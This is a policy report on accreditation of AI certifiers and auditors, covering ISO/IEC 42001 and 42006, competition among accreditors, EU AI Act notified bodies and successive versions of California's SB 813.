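# Third-party accreditation of AI developers and auditors: competing accreditors, weakened standards and effects on behaviour

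## What accreditation is and where competition can arise

Accreditation is a formal finding that an organisation is competent and independent enough to audit or certify others. An accreditor grants accreditation, monitors it and can withdraw it. Product testing, food, medicine and accounting have long used accreditation. In the 2020s, researchers, companies and governments began to apply it to artificial intelligence, where the organisations being audited or certified are developers, the companies that build AI systems. People also use "accreditation" to mean an outside body's approval of a developer's safety practices.

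Accreditation addresses an information problem. A hospital that buys an AI system, a court that hears a claim about one and a regulator that supervises it cannot see how the developer built and tested it. *AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two kinds of hidden quality. Outsiders can discover credence attributes, such as whether a system treats different groups fairly or withstands rare attacks, only after many observations or at great cost. They can never observe Potemkin attributes, such as how much testing a system had before release, because these concern what happened inside the company. Outsiders therefore struggle to pick a good supplier and, later, to check that it keeps its promises.

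An auditor with access to the company can inspect it on an outsider's behalf. But the thoroughness of an audit is itself a Potemkin attribute. A clean report may come from a sound developer or a lax auditor, and the reader usually can't tell which. The doubt grows when the developer chooses and pays the auditor. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, surveyed audit schemes in the United States and found an accreditation requirement in every scheme where the audited party chooses and pays its third-party auditor. Their table lists no such requirement for schemes run by public inspectors, such as nursing-home inspection. Accreditation seems to be a response to auditors depending on the parties they audit for income.

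In an early proposal for AI, Cihon and colleagues described certification programmes built on governance criteria that outlast changes in the technology, such as ethics training for developers, along with technical criteria that change as the technology does. In another, Raji and colleagues proposed accrediting AI auditors and creating an oversight board to monitor them and set the scope and standards of their work.

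### The terms

The standard vocabulary comes from *Conformity assessment* (2020), a glossary by two international standards organisations, ISO and IEC. It defines an audit as a process of gathering relevant information about something and judging objectively how far it meets requirements set beforehand. An audit need not end in a certificate. Certification is a third party's statement that the requirements are met. A third party is independent of the supplier and has no interest in the product as a user. An outside consultant who audits a company on its behalf and under its control counts as a first party.

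ISO/IEC defines accreditation as a third party's statement that an assessor is competent, impartial and consistent in specific tasks. Accreditation to certify food hygiene therefore does not cover AI. According to the glossary containing this definition, such statements give no legal guarantee by themselves.

An auditor is anyone who checks a developer's claims, controls or systems against stated criteria. A certifier is a body that examines an organisation or product and issues a certificate that it meets a standard. Under these definitions, an outside body that approves a developer's own safety practices is certifying the developer. Hospitals and colleges call this accreditation, and some AI proposals use the word in the same way, so the reader has to check in each case who is being assessed.

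Designation, registration and licensing are acts of government. A government that designates an auditor recognises it as qualified. Registration puts the auditor on a list, perhaps after very little checking. A licence permits work that the law otherwise forbids. Legislators in California have called an AI auditor with government recognition an independent verification organization (IVO). Raji and colleagues note that accreditation typically comes from a non-governmental body and licensing from the public sector, but the distinction is not always clear. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 765/2008* (2008), accreditation is itself an exercise of public authority.

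### One chain, and the money in it

In January 2025 Anthropic (2025), the developer of the Claude models, announced that it had been certified under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. Schellman Compliance, an American firm, certified Anthropic, and the ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB), also American, accredited Schellman.

According to ANAB's *International Recognition*, ANAB is vouched for by the Global Accreditation Cooperation (Global ACI), an association whose members assess one another and accept one another's accreditations as equally reliable. Global ACI was registered in New Zealand in December 2024 and admitted 103 full members in October 2025, according to *A short History of the Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated* by ILAC, one of its two predecessors. The chain therefore ends with accreditors who vouch for one another,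 with no higher accreditor above them. This gives each of them some reason to go easy on the others, but also some reason to protect the name they share.

Each organisation in the accreditation chain pays the one that judges it. In schemes of this kind, the developer pays the certifier and can compare several first, as ISO, the standards organisation, advises. The certifier pays the accreditor. ANAB, for example, charges an initial application fee and then charges for a separate application for each standard. Over a five-year cycle, it then assesses the certifier's office every year and carries out a yearly "witness" assessment, in which it watches the certifier at work. Accreditors pay their association; IAF (2023), the other predecessor of Global ACI, had rules for its members' annual fees.

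Price lists from other accreditors give a better idea of the incentives. The Singapore Accreditation Council's *Accreditation of Management Systems Certification Bodies Fee Schedule* (2018) lists charges of S$1,000 per programme to apply, S$1,000 per day of an assessor's work and S$2,000 per programme each year, plus S$75 a year for every accredited certificate. A certifier with 200 such certificates would owe S$15,000 a year in levies, far more than the fixed annual fee. IOAS (2026), which accredits certifiers in fields such as textiles and farming, also bases part of its annual fee on the number of organisations that hold a certificate from the certifier, up to a cap of 600. An accreditor paid this way earns more when its certifiers issue more certificates, and it loses income if it suspends one with many certificates. Fee schedules cannot show whether this affects its decisions.

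In the European Union, governments have final oversight of accreditation. Each member state appoints a single national accreditor, which must operate without profit and hold no stake in the bodies it assesses. The state must ensure that the accreditor has enough money, including for tasks that do not pay for themselves. Other national accreditors evaluate it, as in the Global ACI, but the state must also monitor it regularly and step in when it fails.

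### Two levels of competition

Rivalry can arise among auditors or among the bodies that accredit them, and the two have different consequences.

Suppose first that many auditors answer to one accreditor. The auditors compete for developers on price, speed and expertise, and possibly on leniency. Developers can engage in certifier shopping, which means choosing, or trying in turn, the certifiers most likely to give a favourable result. The accreditor sets a minimum standard, and an auditor that falls below it risks suspension if the accreditor notices. The UK government's Responsible Technology Adoption Unit warned in *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023) that a "race to the bottom" among certifiers could discredit even the trustworthy ones. The same post also makes a case for letting newcomers in, since start-ups may bring better techniques and setting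 the bar for accreditation too high would keep them out.

Competition between accreditors can lower the minimum standard, because an auditor that finds one accreditor strict can apply to another, and accreditors that want its fees have a reason to be accommodating. Accreditor proliferation is growth in the number of accreditors that can approve the same kind of auditor or developer. It already exists for AI in a mild form. BSI (2026), a British certifier, announced in March 2026 that it held accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 from ANAB, the United Kingdom Accreditation Service and the Dutch Raad voor Accreditatie. This shows that a certifier can have a choice of accreditor, though obtaining all three accreditations does not suggest that BSI was trying to avoid scrutiny.

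European law largely removes that choice. National accreditors may not compete with each other, and a certifier must normally apply in its own country. It may apply elsewhere if its country has no accreditor, or if the national accreditor does not cover the activity or has not passed peer evaluation for it. Gaps in coverage could matter for AI because the field is young and some national accreditors may start covering it later than others.

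EA, the association of European accreditors, defends its members' monopoly in *Position on the revision of Regulation (EC) No 765/2008 on accreditation* (2025), predicting that competition would bring fragmentation and "accreditation shopping". This is an interested party's argument, and the paper cites no case in which this happened. The law has not kept every rival out. The European Commission's *'Non-national accreditation bodies' that claim to provide accreditation* (2013) concerned bodies that claimed to accredit in Europe alongside the national accreditors or in direct competition with them.

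A certifier can also operate without accreditation. ISO's *How to become a certification body* leaves that decision to the certifier, and ISO tells buyers that an unaccredited certifier is not necessarily disreputable. Where neither law nor customers require accreditation, even a single strict accreditor faces some competition, because certifiers can choose to go without it.

### Lower standards and different standards

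Standard slackening means that an organisation has to do less to pass. The rule-writer may drop a requirement or change "must" to "should". Even if the written standard stays the same, auditors can accept weaker evidence or visit for two days instead of five.

Cihon and colleagues describe two ways for certification to fail, which roughly match the distinction between weak application and weak rules. Weak application produces symbol-substance decoupling, in which the certificate is false because the developer does not meet the criteria. Weak rules produce means-ends decoupling, in which the certificate is accurate but meeting the criteria does not achieve the scheme's purpose. Rules that were badly aimed from the start also produce this second failure. Anyone with a copy of the rules can see that they have been weakened, but weaker application is much harder to detect. The most direct method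 is a back-check, in which a second party repeats an inspection to test whether the first was accurate.

Whether competition is more likely to weaken a standard's text or its application depends partly on who is competing. Certifiers that work to ISO/IEC 42001 share a text that none of them can change alone, so competition among them should weaken only how strictly they apply it, if it weakens anything. The same is true of rival accreditors that assess certifiers against common international standards. Accreditors that write their own rules can also compete on what those rules require.

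Standards can also diverge without becoming weaker. One accreditor of developers might demand strong protection against model theft but little testing, while another demands extensive tests for dangerous abilities but little protection against theft. Neither is laxer than the other, but their approvals are not comparable, and a customer would be wrong to treat them as equivalent. Divergence can also arise when inspectors apply the same written standard. Raji and colleagues cite a study in which food-safety inspectors who observed the same conditions disagreed 60 percent of the time about how to apply the health code.

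Some divergence between accreditors' standards may be healthy. Cihon and colleagues criticise uniform criteria that ignore local circumstances, and nobody yet knows the best way to assess an advanced AI system, so trying several approaches could show which work better. Divergence becomes a problem when developers can choose their accreditor. A company with excellent security and poor testing can go to the accreditor that emphasises security, while a company with the opposite strengths goes to the one that emphasises testing, and both pass without changing anything. Even if neither accreditor lowers its standards, each developer faces an easier assessment than it would, on average, if accreditors were assigned at random.

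### The accreditation gap

The accreditation gap is the difference in legal treatment, market access or reputation between accredited and unaccredited organisations. For example, a law might shield accredited developers from some lawsuits, or a government might buy only from them. The gap gives organisations a reason to seek accreditation. It also makes the two groups hard to compare, because the organisations that seek accreditation may have been better or worse than the others to begin with, which is a selection effect. A treatment effect is a change in behaviour that accreditation itself causes.

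In a hypothetical group of 100 developers, 40 are careful and have 2 serious incidents a year each, while 60 are careless and have 8 each. All the careful developers and 10 of the careless ones obtain accreditation, and none of them changes its conduct. The 50 accredited developers then average 3.2 incidents a year and the 50 unaccredited ones average 8. The whole difference of 4.8 is due to selection, although it could be mistaken for an effect of accreditation.

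Now suppose that accreditation prevents one incident at each accredited developer. Their average drops to 2.2 and the difference grows to 5.8, of which accreditation caused 1.

Unaccredited developers may react too. If they give up on the customers who want accreditation and do less safety work, they might go from 8 incidents each to 9. The difference between the groups would then be 6.8, the figure most favourable to the scheme so far. But the total would be 560 incidents, 110 among accredited developers and 450 among the others, which is the same as before the scheme existed. Unaccredited developers could instead improve in order to catch up, which would make a useful scheme look weaker than it is.

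Real comparisons carry the same ambiguity. Cihon and colleagues report that certification under ISO 14001, an environmental management standard, correlates with companies having environmental practices, and that those practices correlate with better environmental performance. They also report that firms with higher revenues tend to adopt certification more substantively, because they can afford to. If money makes a firm both cleaner and more serious about its certificate, then money, rather than certification, explains part of the correlation. Assigning accreditation at random would deal with selection, but it would not fully deal with reactions among the unaccredited, because those reactions would change the comparison group.

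The questions are therefore whether having several accreditors or certifiers makes it easier to pass, whether any such weakening occurs in the written standards or in how they are applied, whether standards diverge, and how the gap between accredited and unaccredited organisations changes the behaviour of both. The report starts with the existing rules, international and European and then American, because they determine who can compete with whom. It then covers economic theory and models of AI developers under private regulators, whose predictions are only as good as their assumptions. Next come randomised trials, which can isolate treatment effects but in settings far from AI, and statistical studies, which cover real markets but control less well for selection. The report then turns to the histories of sectors with several accreditors and comparisons of accredited with unaccredited organisations.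 The record of AI auditors and developers themselves comes last because it is so short.

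## Accreditation of AI certifiers under international standards and EU law

An accredited ISO/IEC 42001 certificate involves four standards. The certified company follows ISO/IEC 42001. Its certifier follows ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general rules for certifying management systems, and ISO/IEC 42006, which adds rules for AI. The accreditor that assesses the certifier follows ISO/IEC 17011. All four are voluntary, although a law or a large customer can make them compulsory in practice.

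### What the certificate covers

A management system is the set of policies, objectives and processes an organisation uses to run an area of its work. ISO/IEC 42001, published in late 2023, sets requirements for AI management systems. These cover leadership, risk management, operational controls, performance evaluation and continual improvement, according to *Artificial Intelligence Management Systems (AIMS)*, a page by UKAS, the United Kingdom's national accreditor.

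A company that wants a certificate first decides which of its activities the management system will cover. It then assesses the risks of its AI systems and their possible effects on people, chooses controls to deal with them, assigns responsibilities and audits itself regularly. It may leave out some of the controls in the standard's annex if it gives its reasons in a document called the statement of applicability. Two certified companies may therefore have different controls, and one certificate may cover a single service while another covers a whole business. Readynez's *ISO/IEC 42001 Certification and Accreditation*, a guide from a training company, warns buyers that a certificate for a narrow advisory service offers no assurance about a wider range of AI products.

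The auditors examine how the company manages AI rather than testing its models. If a developer's rules call for tests of dangerous abilities before each release, an auditor can ask to see the rule, the test records and evidence that a manager acted on the results. The auditor does not rerun the tests or judge whether the model is safe enough to release, so a developer with poor tests and excellent records could pass. ISO/IEC 42006 (2025) requires every certificate to state that it does not authorise the labelling of products, processes or services. Product certification has its own standard, ISO/IEC 17065, though a product scheme can use an existing ISO/IEC 42001 certificate to avoid duplicate work.

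Schiff (2026), in *Strategies for Harmonizing Fragmented AI Ethics Frameworks, Standards, and Regulations*, lists ISO/IEC 42001 among standards for organisational processes. He argues that auditors can verify compliance with process standards more easily, but that companies may satisfy them by ticking boxes. Standards that set targets for a system's performance are harder to audit, and companies can game them. When certifiers compete, it matters most how much a process standard leaves to the auditor's judgement. The question of whether a company has assessed its risks adequately has no numerical answer, so a lenient auditor and a strict one can both claim to have applied the same text.

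### What the certifier has to do

ISO/IEC 17021-1 sets a three-year certification cycle. In the two-stage initial audit, the certifier first reviews the company's documents and readiness, then checks whether the company does what the documents describe. Surveillance audits follow in the first and second years, and the company has to pass a recertification audit before the certificate expires. If the management system persistently or seriously fails the requirements, or the company refuses a surveillance audit, the certifier suspends the certificate. If the company does not fix the problem in the time allowed, the certifier withdraws the certificate or reduces its scope. The company pays the certifier that makes these decisions, and a withdrawal usually ends the fees.

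ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, tightens the general rules. A certifier may not advise its ISO/IEC 42001 clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk, and it may not carry out their internal audits, whatever they are called. It can teach public courses if the content is generic. During an audit, it can point out opportunities for improvement but cannot recommend specific solutions. These rules address the problem of auditors checking their own advice, but they do not change who pays for the audit.

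The experience required of each auditor is modest. An auditor needs four years of practical work in information technology or data protection, at least one year of work related to AI systems and 24 hours of audit training. The auditor must also have completed either ten audit days or three full audits of management systems in the past five years. The team together must understand the client's kind of AI. When the client is an advanced developer, this requirement matters more than any individual's year of AI experience. Until the end of 2027, lead auditors may count three information-security audits in place of the three AI audits that the standard will later require.

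Several other provisions affect how far certifiers can compete by doing less work. Certifiers may not outsource audits, and a binding annex governs how they calculate audit time. Without it, the easiest way for a certifier to undercut a rival would be to offer a shorter audit. Certifiers must also hold liability cover in proportion to their clients' turnover. This probably makes the largest developers expensive to take on, and may leave those developers with fewer certifiers to choose from.

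The rule on confidential material leaves more room for leniency. Before the audit, the certifier asks whether the client will withhold anything, such as source code or raw data. If the certifier decides that it cannot audit the system adequately without that material, the audit has to wait until the client arranges access. But the certifier judges what counts as adequate, and it has a commercial reason to proceed.

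Accredited certification began before there were AI-specific rules for certifiers. Anthropic announced its accredited certificate in January 2025, six months before those rules were published as ISO/IEC 42006. Certifiers may therefore have faced different requirements for early certificates than for later ones, although the standard for developers, ISO/IEC 42001, stayed the same.

### How the accreditor checks the certifier

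Under ISO/IEC 17011, an accreditor may not itself certify or advise the organisations it assesses. A certifier applies for a particular scope, in this case ISO/IEC 42001. The accreditor's assessors review its procedures, visit its office, examine client files and watch its auditors at work. Someone who took no part in the assessment then decides whether to grant accreditation. Accreditors also use ISO/IEC 42006 as their list of criteria for AI. UKAS ran a pilot programme before it granted its first accreditation in this field, to BSI, and assessed BSI's technical ability and management during and after the pilot.

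The accreditor continues to monitor a certifier after accrediting it, and can restrict, suspend or withdraw the accreditation. EU law requires national accreditors to do one of these within a reasonable time if a certifier is no longer competent or has seriously breached its obligations.

When assessors watch an audit, nobody repeats the inspection, so the visit is not a back-check. The auditors know that the accreditor is present and have good reason to be thorough that day. Such visits should be good at exposing auditors who don't understand AI, but they are less likely to expose competent auditors who are lenient with valuable clients. To detect that leniency, the accreditor depends mainly on reading files that the certifier wrote.

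### Several accreditors and one set of rules

At least five accreditors have approved certifiers for ISO/IEC 42001. Three of them, ANAB, UKAS and the Dutch Raad voor Accreditatie (RvA), accredited BSI. The RvA has also accredited DNV, a Norwegian certifier, and Italy's Accredia has accredited the French group Bureau Veritas (*ISO/IEC 42001 Certification*). JAS-ANZ, which serves Australia and New Zealand, had accredited four certifiers by September 2026 (Lagonsin, 2026, *A Good Certification Group wins AI standard accreditation*). The newest of the four, A Good Certification Group, advertises audits that leave clients better off. That is a natural way to compete for business, but it brings the auditor close to giving the advice that ISO/IEC 42006 forbids.

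These accreditors accept one another's decisions through the Global Accreditation Cooperation (2026), or Global ACI. On 1 January 2026, a single Global ACI arrangement replaced the separate ones run by its predecessors, the IAF (mainly for certifiers) and ILAC (mainly for laboratories and inspectors). *A New Era of Global Trust*, by the Canadian laboratory accreditor CALA, says the merger is meant to reduce duplication, harmonise policies and make the application of standards more consistent.

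An accreditor earns this recognition through peer evaluation, in which assessors from other accreditors periodically examine its work against ISO/IEC 17011. Regional groups organise much of this evaluation and are also evaluated themselves. According to the Inter-American Accreditation Cooperation, for example, a regional group gained recognition under ILAC's arrangement for laboratories only after a team of independent peers had examined its technical and operational competence.

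Peer evaluation holds accreditors to a common minimum standard. An accreditor that falls below it can lose recognition, which would make it of little use to certifiers with international clients. But peer evaluation assesses competence, so accreditors can still compete on price, speed and convenience, and on strictness where the standards leave room for judgement.

Mutual recognition, which UKAS's *Celebrating the launch of Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated* describes as "accredited once, accepted everywhere", could strengthen accreditors' incentive to undercut one another. If buyers treated all accreditations as equal, a certifier would gain nothing by choosing a strict accreditor over a cheap and accommodating one. BSI's behaviour suggests that buyers do distinguish between accreditations, which gives accreditors that compete on reputation a reason to stay strict. BSI already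 had two accreditations that should have sufficed worldwide, but it obtained a third from ANAB and explained that ANAB's approval would give the American market confidence.

Only evidence can show which of these pressures is stronger. Three accreditors assess BSI for the same standard, so comparing their findings audit by audit would show whether one is consistently easier to satisfy. However, accreditors normally keep such findings confidential.

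### One accreditor per country in the EU

Some countries have more than one internationally recognised accreditor. In the United States, IAS (*Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Launch Unites International Bodies and Builds Worldwide Trust*, 2026) belongs to the same global arrangement as ANAB. By contrast, EU Regulation 765/2008 allows only one accreditor per member state, and a state that could not sustain its own uses another's. The regulation also bans accreditors from competing with each other, including over voluntary certificates such as ISO/IEC 42001, because EU legislators intended the accreditation rules to cover both regulated and unregulated areas.

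The monopoly exists because one body must have final authority. A European Commission staff paper (2013) calls accreditation the last level of control over technical competence, and notes that some European requirements for accreditors appear stricter than the international standards. The Commission found that several public authorities had nevertheless recognised the services of rival bodies that claimed to accredit. It feared a market in which these rivals could compete but national accreditors could not. The EU Court of Justice has since confirmed that only the single national accreditor may accredit with public authority, according to *The EU Court of Justice* by INAB, the Irish accreditor.

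In *Cross border European accreditation in practice (Position Update)*, Orgalim, a federation of European technology manufacturers, supports both non-competition and mutual recognition but objects that the rules on applying across borders are so strict that they cause difficulties. The accreditors, through European Accreditation, want the revised regulation to keep covering voluntary certification.

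The European rule binds a certifier according to where it is established, so an international group has more freedom than a local firm. DEKRA's *International AI Management System (AIMS) ISO/IEC 42001* (2025) announced that ANAB had accredited DEKRA Certification, Inc., the American company of a German group. This is not improper, and an American business would naturally want American accreditation. However, an accreditor with a national monopoly can still lose business to foreign accreditors when certificates and certifiers cross borders.

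### Notified bodies under the AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, creates a separate system for AI products, in which member states designate organisations, called notified bodies, to assess products before they go on sale. Each state appoints a notifying authority, which checks applicants for independence, competence and resources. The authority designates those that qualify and notifies the Commission and the other states. The state may have its national accreditor do the assessment and monitoring, but the government still decides which organisations to designate.

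In Germany, authorities that already designate notified bodies for products such as medical devices and radio equipment will do the same for AI in those products unless legislators decide otherwise, according to *Notification*, a page by the network regulator, Bundesnetzagentur. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, lets a body make a single application under both the AI Act and a product law if the product law has such a procedure. It also introduced codes for products, biometric systems and types of AI technology, and a body may assess only the kinds of system whose codes are in its designation.

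Only some of the systems that the Act classes as high-risk need a notified body:

| What the provider wants to sell | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| AI that serves as a safety component of a regulated product, such as a medical device | A notified body or the manufacturer, depending on the product law |
| A biometric system, such as remote face recognition | The provider, if it has applied official European standards or common specifications in full; otherwise a notified body |
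| A biometric system for police, immigration or asylum authorities | The same choice, but a public market surveillance authority takes the place of the notified body |
| A system for another high-risk use, such as hiring, education or credit scoring | The provider |
| A general-purpose AI model, as distinct from a system built on it | No notified body; the Commission supervises the provider |

*AIA Responsibilities of the MS* (Zenner, 2024) lists the arrangement for police, immigration and asylum systems among member states' duties. Where a product law lets a manufacturer assess its own product, the manufacturer can do so for high-risk AI only if it has also applied official standards or specifications covering all the AI Act's technical requirements. Adding AI to the product does not by itself make an outside assessment compulsory. *Notified bodies*, a guide by the vendor Standard Intelligence,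 points out that providers of other high-risk systems can choose to use a notified body. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate cannot replace any of these assessments because it does not show whether a given product meets the Act's requirements.

Under European law, a certifier normally cannot choose among national accreditors. But under Article 43 of the AI Act, a provider of a biometric system that needs an outside assessment may choose any notified body designated for the purpose, in any member state. Notified bodies therefore compete for fees from the companies they assess, as private certifiers do. A standing group of notifying authorities could help keep practice consistent. The EU AI Office's *MS nominations for Phase III AI Board Subgroups* describes this group as a forum for issues about notified bodies, but a forum for discussion is a weak remedy if some states designate notified bodies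 more readily than others.

The 2026 amendment partly removes the provider's choice of notified body in one case. When a single company has built both a general-purpose model and a high-risk system based on it, the Commission's AI Office is usually responsible for any compulsory outside assessment. The Commission assigns the work to a notified body, which acts on its behalf, and can withdraw the task immediately if the body performs badly. The company still pays the notified body directly, but the Commission selects it, so the body has less to gain from pleasing the company. The arrangement will cover few systems, because most high-risk uses need no outside assessment and the AI Office's role does not extend to AI in regulated products.

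None of this has yet been tested in practice. The amendment postponed the duties for high-risk uses such as biometrics and hiring from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Its preamble cites delays in writing technical standards and in creating national authorities. These delays make each other worse because a biometrics company that has no official standards to follow cannot assess itself and needs a notified body, which a functioning authority must designate.

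Member states had until 2 August 2025 to appoint their notifying and market surveillance authorities. By the Future of Life Institute's count, last updated on 17 June 2026, nine of the 27 had designated both. Notified bodies for medical devices had already complained that such delays were holding up their own designations for AI, according to Medtech Insight's *Notified Bodies Warn Of Hurdles In The Way Of Their AI Designations*.

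For 18 months from 27 July 2026, existing notified bodies for regulated products may assess high-risk AI if an authority has already checked them against the AI Act's main requirements on independence and competence. They must apply for designation under the Act by 28 January 2028, about six months before the duties for those products begin. If many apply near the deadline, the authorities will have to either examine them quickly or leave manufacturers short of assessors, either of which would make strict designation harder.

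### Certificates without accreditation

Where the law does not require a notified body, anyone can sell an AI audit. Unaccredited certifiers can choose whether to follow ISO/IEC 42006. Readynez reports that some certifiers may offer unaccredited audits while accreditation programmes are still developing. It advises buyers to ask for evidence of accreditation, check that the accreditation covers ISO/IEC 42001 and confirm that the accreditor is internationally recognised.

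It is unclear how common such certificates are. BSI (2025) warned of a "wild west" of unchecked providers and "radically different levels of assessment". It said that hundreds of British firms offered AI assurance services, and that AI developers themselves provided many of these services. BSI gains from the warning, since it publishes the standard it recommends as the remedy and sells accredited certification. Its figure covers all kinds of AI assurance services, most of which are unrelated to ISO/IEC 42001 certificates.

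Unaccredited certificates affect competition even if they are rare. An accredited certifier that insists on a full audit has to charge for it. If customers cannot tell its certificate from a cheaper, unaccredited one, the certifier loses business and accreditors lose influence. Buyers have to check whether a certificate is accredited, although they wanted one partly to avoid checking things themselves.

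### Credentials for individual auditors

Rival organisations also certify people. A personal credential shows that its holder has passed an examination or completed training, but it does not entitle the holder to certify companies. Faveri, Auld and Renckens (2024), in *AI Audit Objects, Credentialing, and the Race-to-the-Bottom*, pointed to two early programmes with AI audit training, one from the International Association of Privacy Professionals and one from an association of algorithmic auditors. They expected more to follow. Organisations that profit from each candidate would then compete by making their programmes cheaper and faster, which would lower the quality of training and oversight. They proposed that governments set minimum requirements for auditors' training and credentials.

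The argument is plausible but incomplete. Candidates want a credential that employers respect, and employers soon lose respect for an examination that everybody passes. Whether quality falls depends on how well employers can judge the credentials, and judging them is difficult in a field this new. Faveri and colleagues offer a prediction but do not measure the quality of any programme.

ISO/IEC 17024 sets requirements for organisations that certify people, and an accreditor can assess those organisations against it. TRECCERT, which certifies professionals, announced that ANAB had accredited its credentials for people who audit or implement ISO/IEC 42001 systems, and claims to be the first in the world to obtain this accreditation. According to TRECCERT, ANAB checks that the examination reflects an analysis of the actual job, that the tests are secure, valid and reliable, that decisions are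 impartial, and that holders have to renew their credentials. An organisation that sold an easy examination unrelated to the job should fail such an assessment.

TRECCERT sells its accredited credentials online and on demand, at an introductory price of €519 instead of €699. As Faveri and colleagues would expect, accredited providers therefore still compete on price and speed, but an outside body has checked that they meet a minimum standard. Providers that find this standard too demanding can forgo accreditation, because ISO/IEC 17024 is also voluntary.

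ISO/IEC 42006 also requires accredited certifiers to show that each of their auditors has the specified work experience and audit practice, whatever examinations the auditor has passed. A weak credential alone is therefore not enough to join an audit team. A consultant who sells AI audits independently faces no such check, and a client who sees only the credential may not realise this.

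## Government designation and licensing of AI auditors in the United States

US states have moved faster than the federal government to decide who may audit AI. On 9 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two Acts, SB 813 and AB 1405. Under SB 813, a state agency will designate some auditors as independent verification organizations (IVOs). Under AB 1405, auditors will have to register before selling certain AI audits. Neither Act requires developers to be audited.

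SB 813 went through several versions, which differed in who sets the standard and what a developer gains by meeting it. *SB 813* (2026), a page by the news organisation CalMatters that reproduces the successive texts, shows that the bill began as a measure on how long occupational therapists must keep records. By March 2025 its author, Senator Jerry McNerney, had turned it into a plan for private regulators of AI called multistakeholder regulatory organizations (MROs). Later versions replaced MROs with IVOs.

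| Version of SB 813 | Who would set the standard | What a certificate or audit would do in court |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Each MRO, in its own plan | Defeat a claim for injury or property damage, unless the misconduct was intentional |
| Amendments agreed in April 2025 | Each MRO, subject to minimum rules from the Attorney General | Create a presumption that the developer took due care, which contrary evidence could overcome |
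| First version with a commission | Each IVO, in its own plan | Nothing specified |
| June 2026 | One state commission | Nothing specified |
| Act of September 2026 | Existing standards that a state agency identifies, with methods that each IVO proposes | Count as relevant but not conclusive |

In every version, a single state body approved the auditors, so accreditors would not have competed within California. Auditors would have competed with each other, and the versions differ in how much they let auditors compete on the standard itself.

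### Private regulators and a shield in court

Under the March 2025 version, California's Attorney General would have designated one or more MROs for three years at a time. Each applicant would have had to write a plan for auditing developers, reducing dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and dealing with developers that later fell short. The Attorney General would have considered the applicant's staff, methods and independence from the AI industry, and could have accepted or rejected the plan but not changed it. The Attorney General would have been the only accreditor, but each MRO would have had its own standard.

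The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), an analysis for a hearing that April, found that the bill could allow certifier shopping. A multistakeholder regulatory organization (MRO) could tailor its plan to one segment of the market, but the bill did not limit it to certifying products in that segment. For instance, an MRO approved for its good plan for customer-service chatbots could also have certified software for self-driving cars.

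A certificate would have protected the developer from lawsuits over personal injury and property damage unless the misconduct was intentional. The committee concluded that the protection would also have covered businesses using the product. In its example, a company buys certified driving software for its fleet, notices serious safety problems and puts the cars on the road anyway. A pedestrian dies, and the family cannot hold the company or the developer liable.

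This would have been a very large accreditation gap, and the same size whichever MRO issued the certificate. Suppose a developer expects to pay $10 million in damages. A strict MRO would require $3 million of safety work, and a lenient one $500,000. If either certificate removes the whole $10 million, the developer saves $2.5 million by choosing the lenient MRO. The strict MRO can still appeal to customers who value its name, but its certificate gives the developer no extra protection in court.

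The committee warned of a "race to the bottom", in which MROs would lower their standards to attract clients. It said the Attorney General might not notice because each MRO would audit its own independence and report the result, and the bill provided no other routine monitoring beyond an annual report.

The bill's one strong deterrent was the Attorney General's power to revoke an MRO's designation if a product it had certified caused significant harm. Revocation would ruin an organisation that depends on certification fees. But the penalty would come only after the harm, and an Attorney General might hesitate to use it if few other MROs could take over.

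Few organisations might well have qualified for designation. Fathom, the bill's sponsor, told the committee that only a handful probably had the necessary expertise, and counted itself among them. A coalition of child-advocacy and technology-policy groups doubted that anyone except Fathom could qualify. The coalition also read the bill as requiring at least one designation even if no applicant was good enough. If these groups were right, California would have risked a weakly supervised monopoly rather than competition that drove standards down.

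Supporters of the bill, including a group of academics and civil society experts, argued that AI changes too quickly for traditional agencies to regulate. They expected independent experts to write strong standards that left room for innovation, while remaining accountable to government. This argument supports private standard-setting, but it does not justify letting a certificate defeat a lawsuit. The Consumer Attorneys of California, who represent injured people, pointed out that courts already consider whether a defendant followed industry standards. A developer certified by a rigorous MRO could cite the certificate to argue that it had taken due care, but the victim would still have a case if the MRO's standards were inadequate.

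McNerney agreed to replace the shield with a rebuttable presumption that the developer had taken due care. A claimant could have overcome it with contrary evidence, perhaps including evidence that the MRO was lax, so the choice of MRO would have started to matter in court. The amendments also required the Attorney General to set conflict-of-interest rules for MROs and minimum requirements for their plans.

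### From a state commission to a state agency

The next major version gave a new state commission the power to designate IVOs and dropped the presumption. Each IVO would still have written its own plan, now including its own definition of an acceptable level of risk, and the commission could not have changed it. Two IVOs could therefore have approved products at different levels of risk without breaking any rules. But because approval would have carried no legal benefit, developers would have had less reason to look for the more lenient IVO.

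By June 2026 the commission was to write the standards itself. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) describes a minimum compliance standard, which would show whether a system met state legal requirements, and an advanced safety standard, which would show whether it substantially exceeded them. IVOs would specialise in the advanced tier, and outside experts could submit advanced standards for the commission to evaluate.

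This version best protected against both divergence and weaker written rules, because IVOs could not have competed by rewriting the standard. They could still have applied it leniently, because "substantially exceeds" is a matter of judgement and a developer that paid for an advanced audit would want to pass.

The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, argued that the advanced tier would give developers who exceed the minimum a credible way to show it. In principle, this could push standards up, because meeting a demanding standard is stronger proof of quality. This works only if customers understand the difference between the tiers and care about it.

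Trade associations also opposed this version. The California Chamber of Commerce said that no seven people could have the expertise to judge standards for fields as different as healthcare, finance and cybersecurity. It also asked whether the standards would be advice or would in effect be regulation, and whether the commission would have to follow the state's normal rulemaking procedure. TechNet, which represents technology companies, objected to adding a Californian definition of good practice to those emerging in other states. In 2025 it had urged the state to build on the work of established bodies such as ISO.

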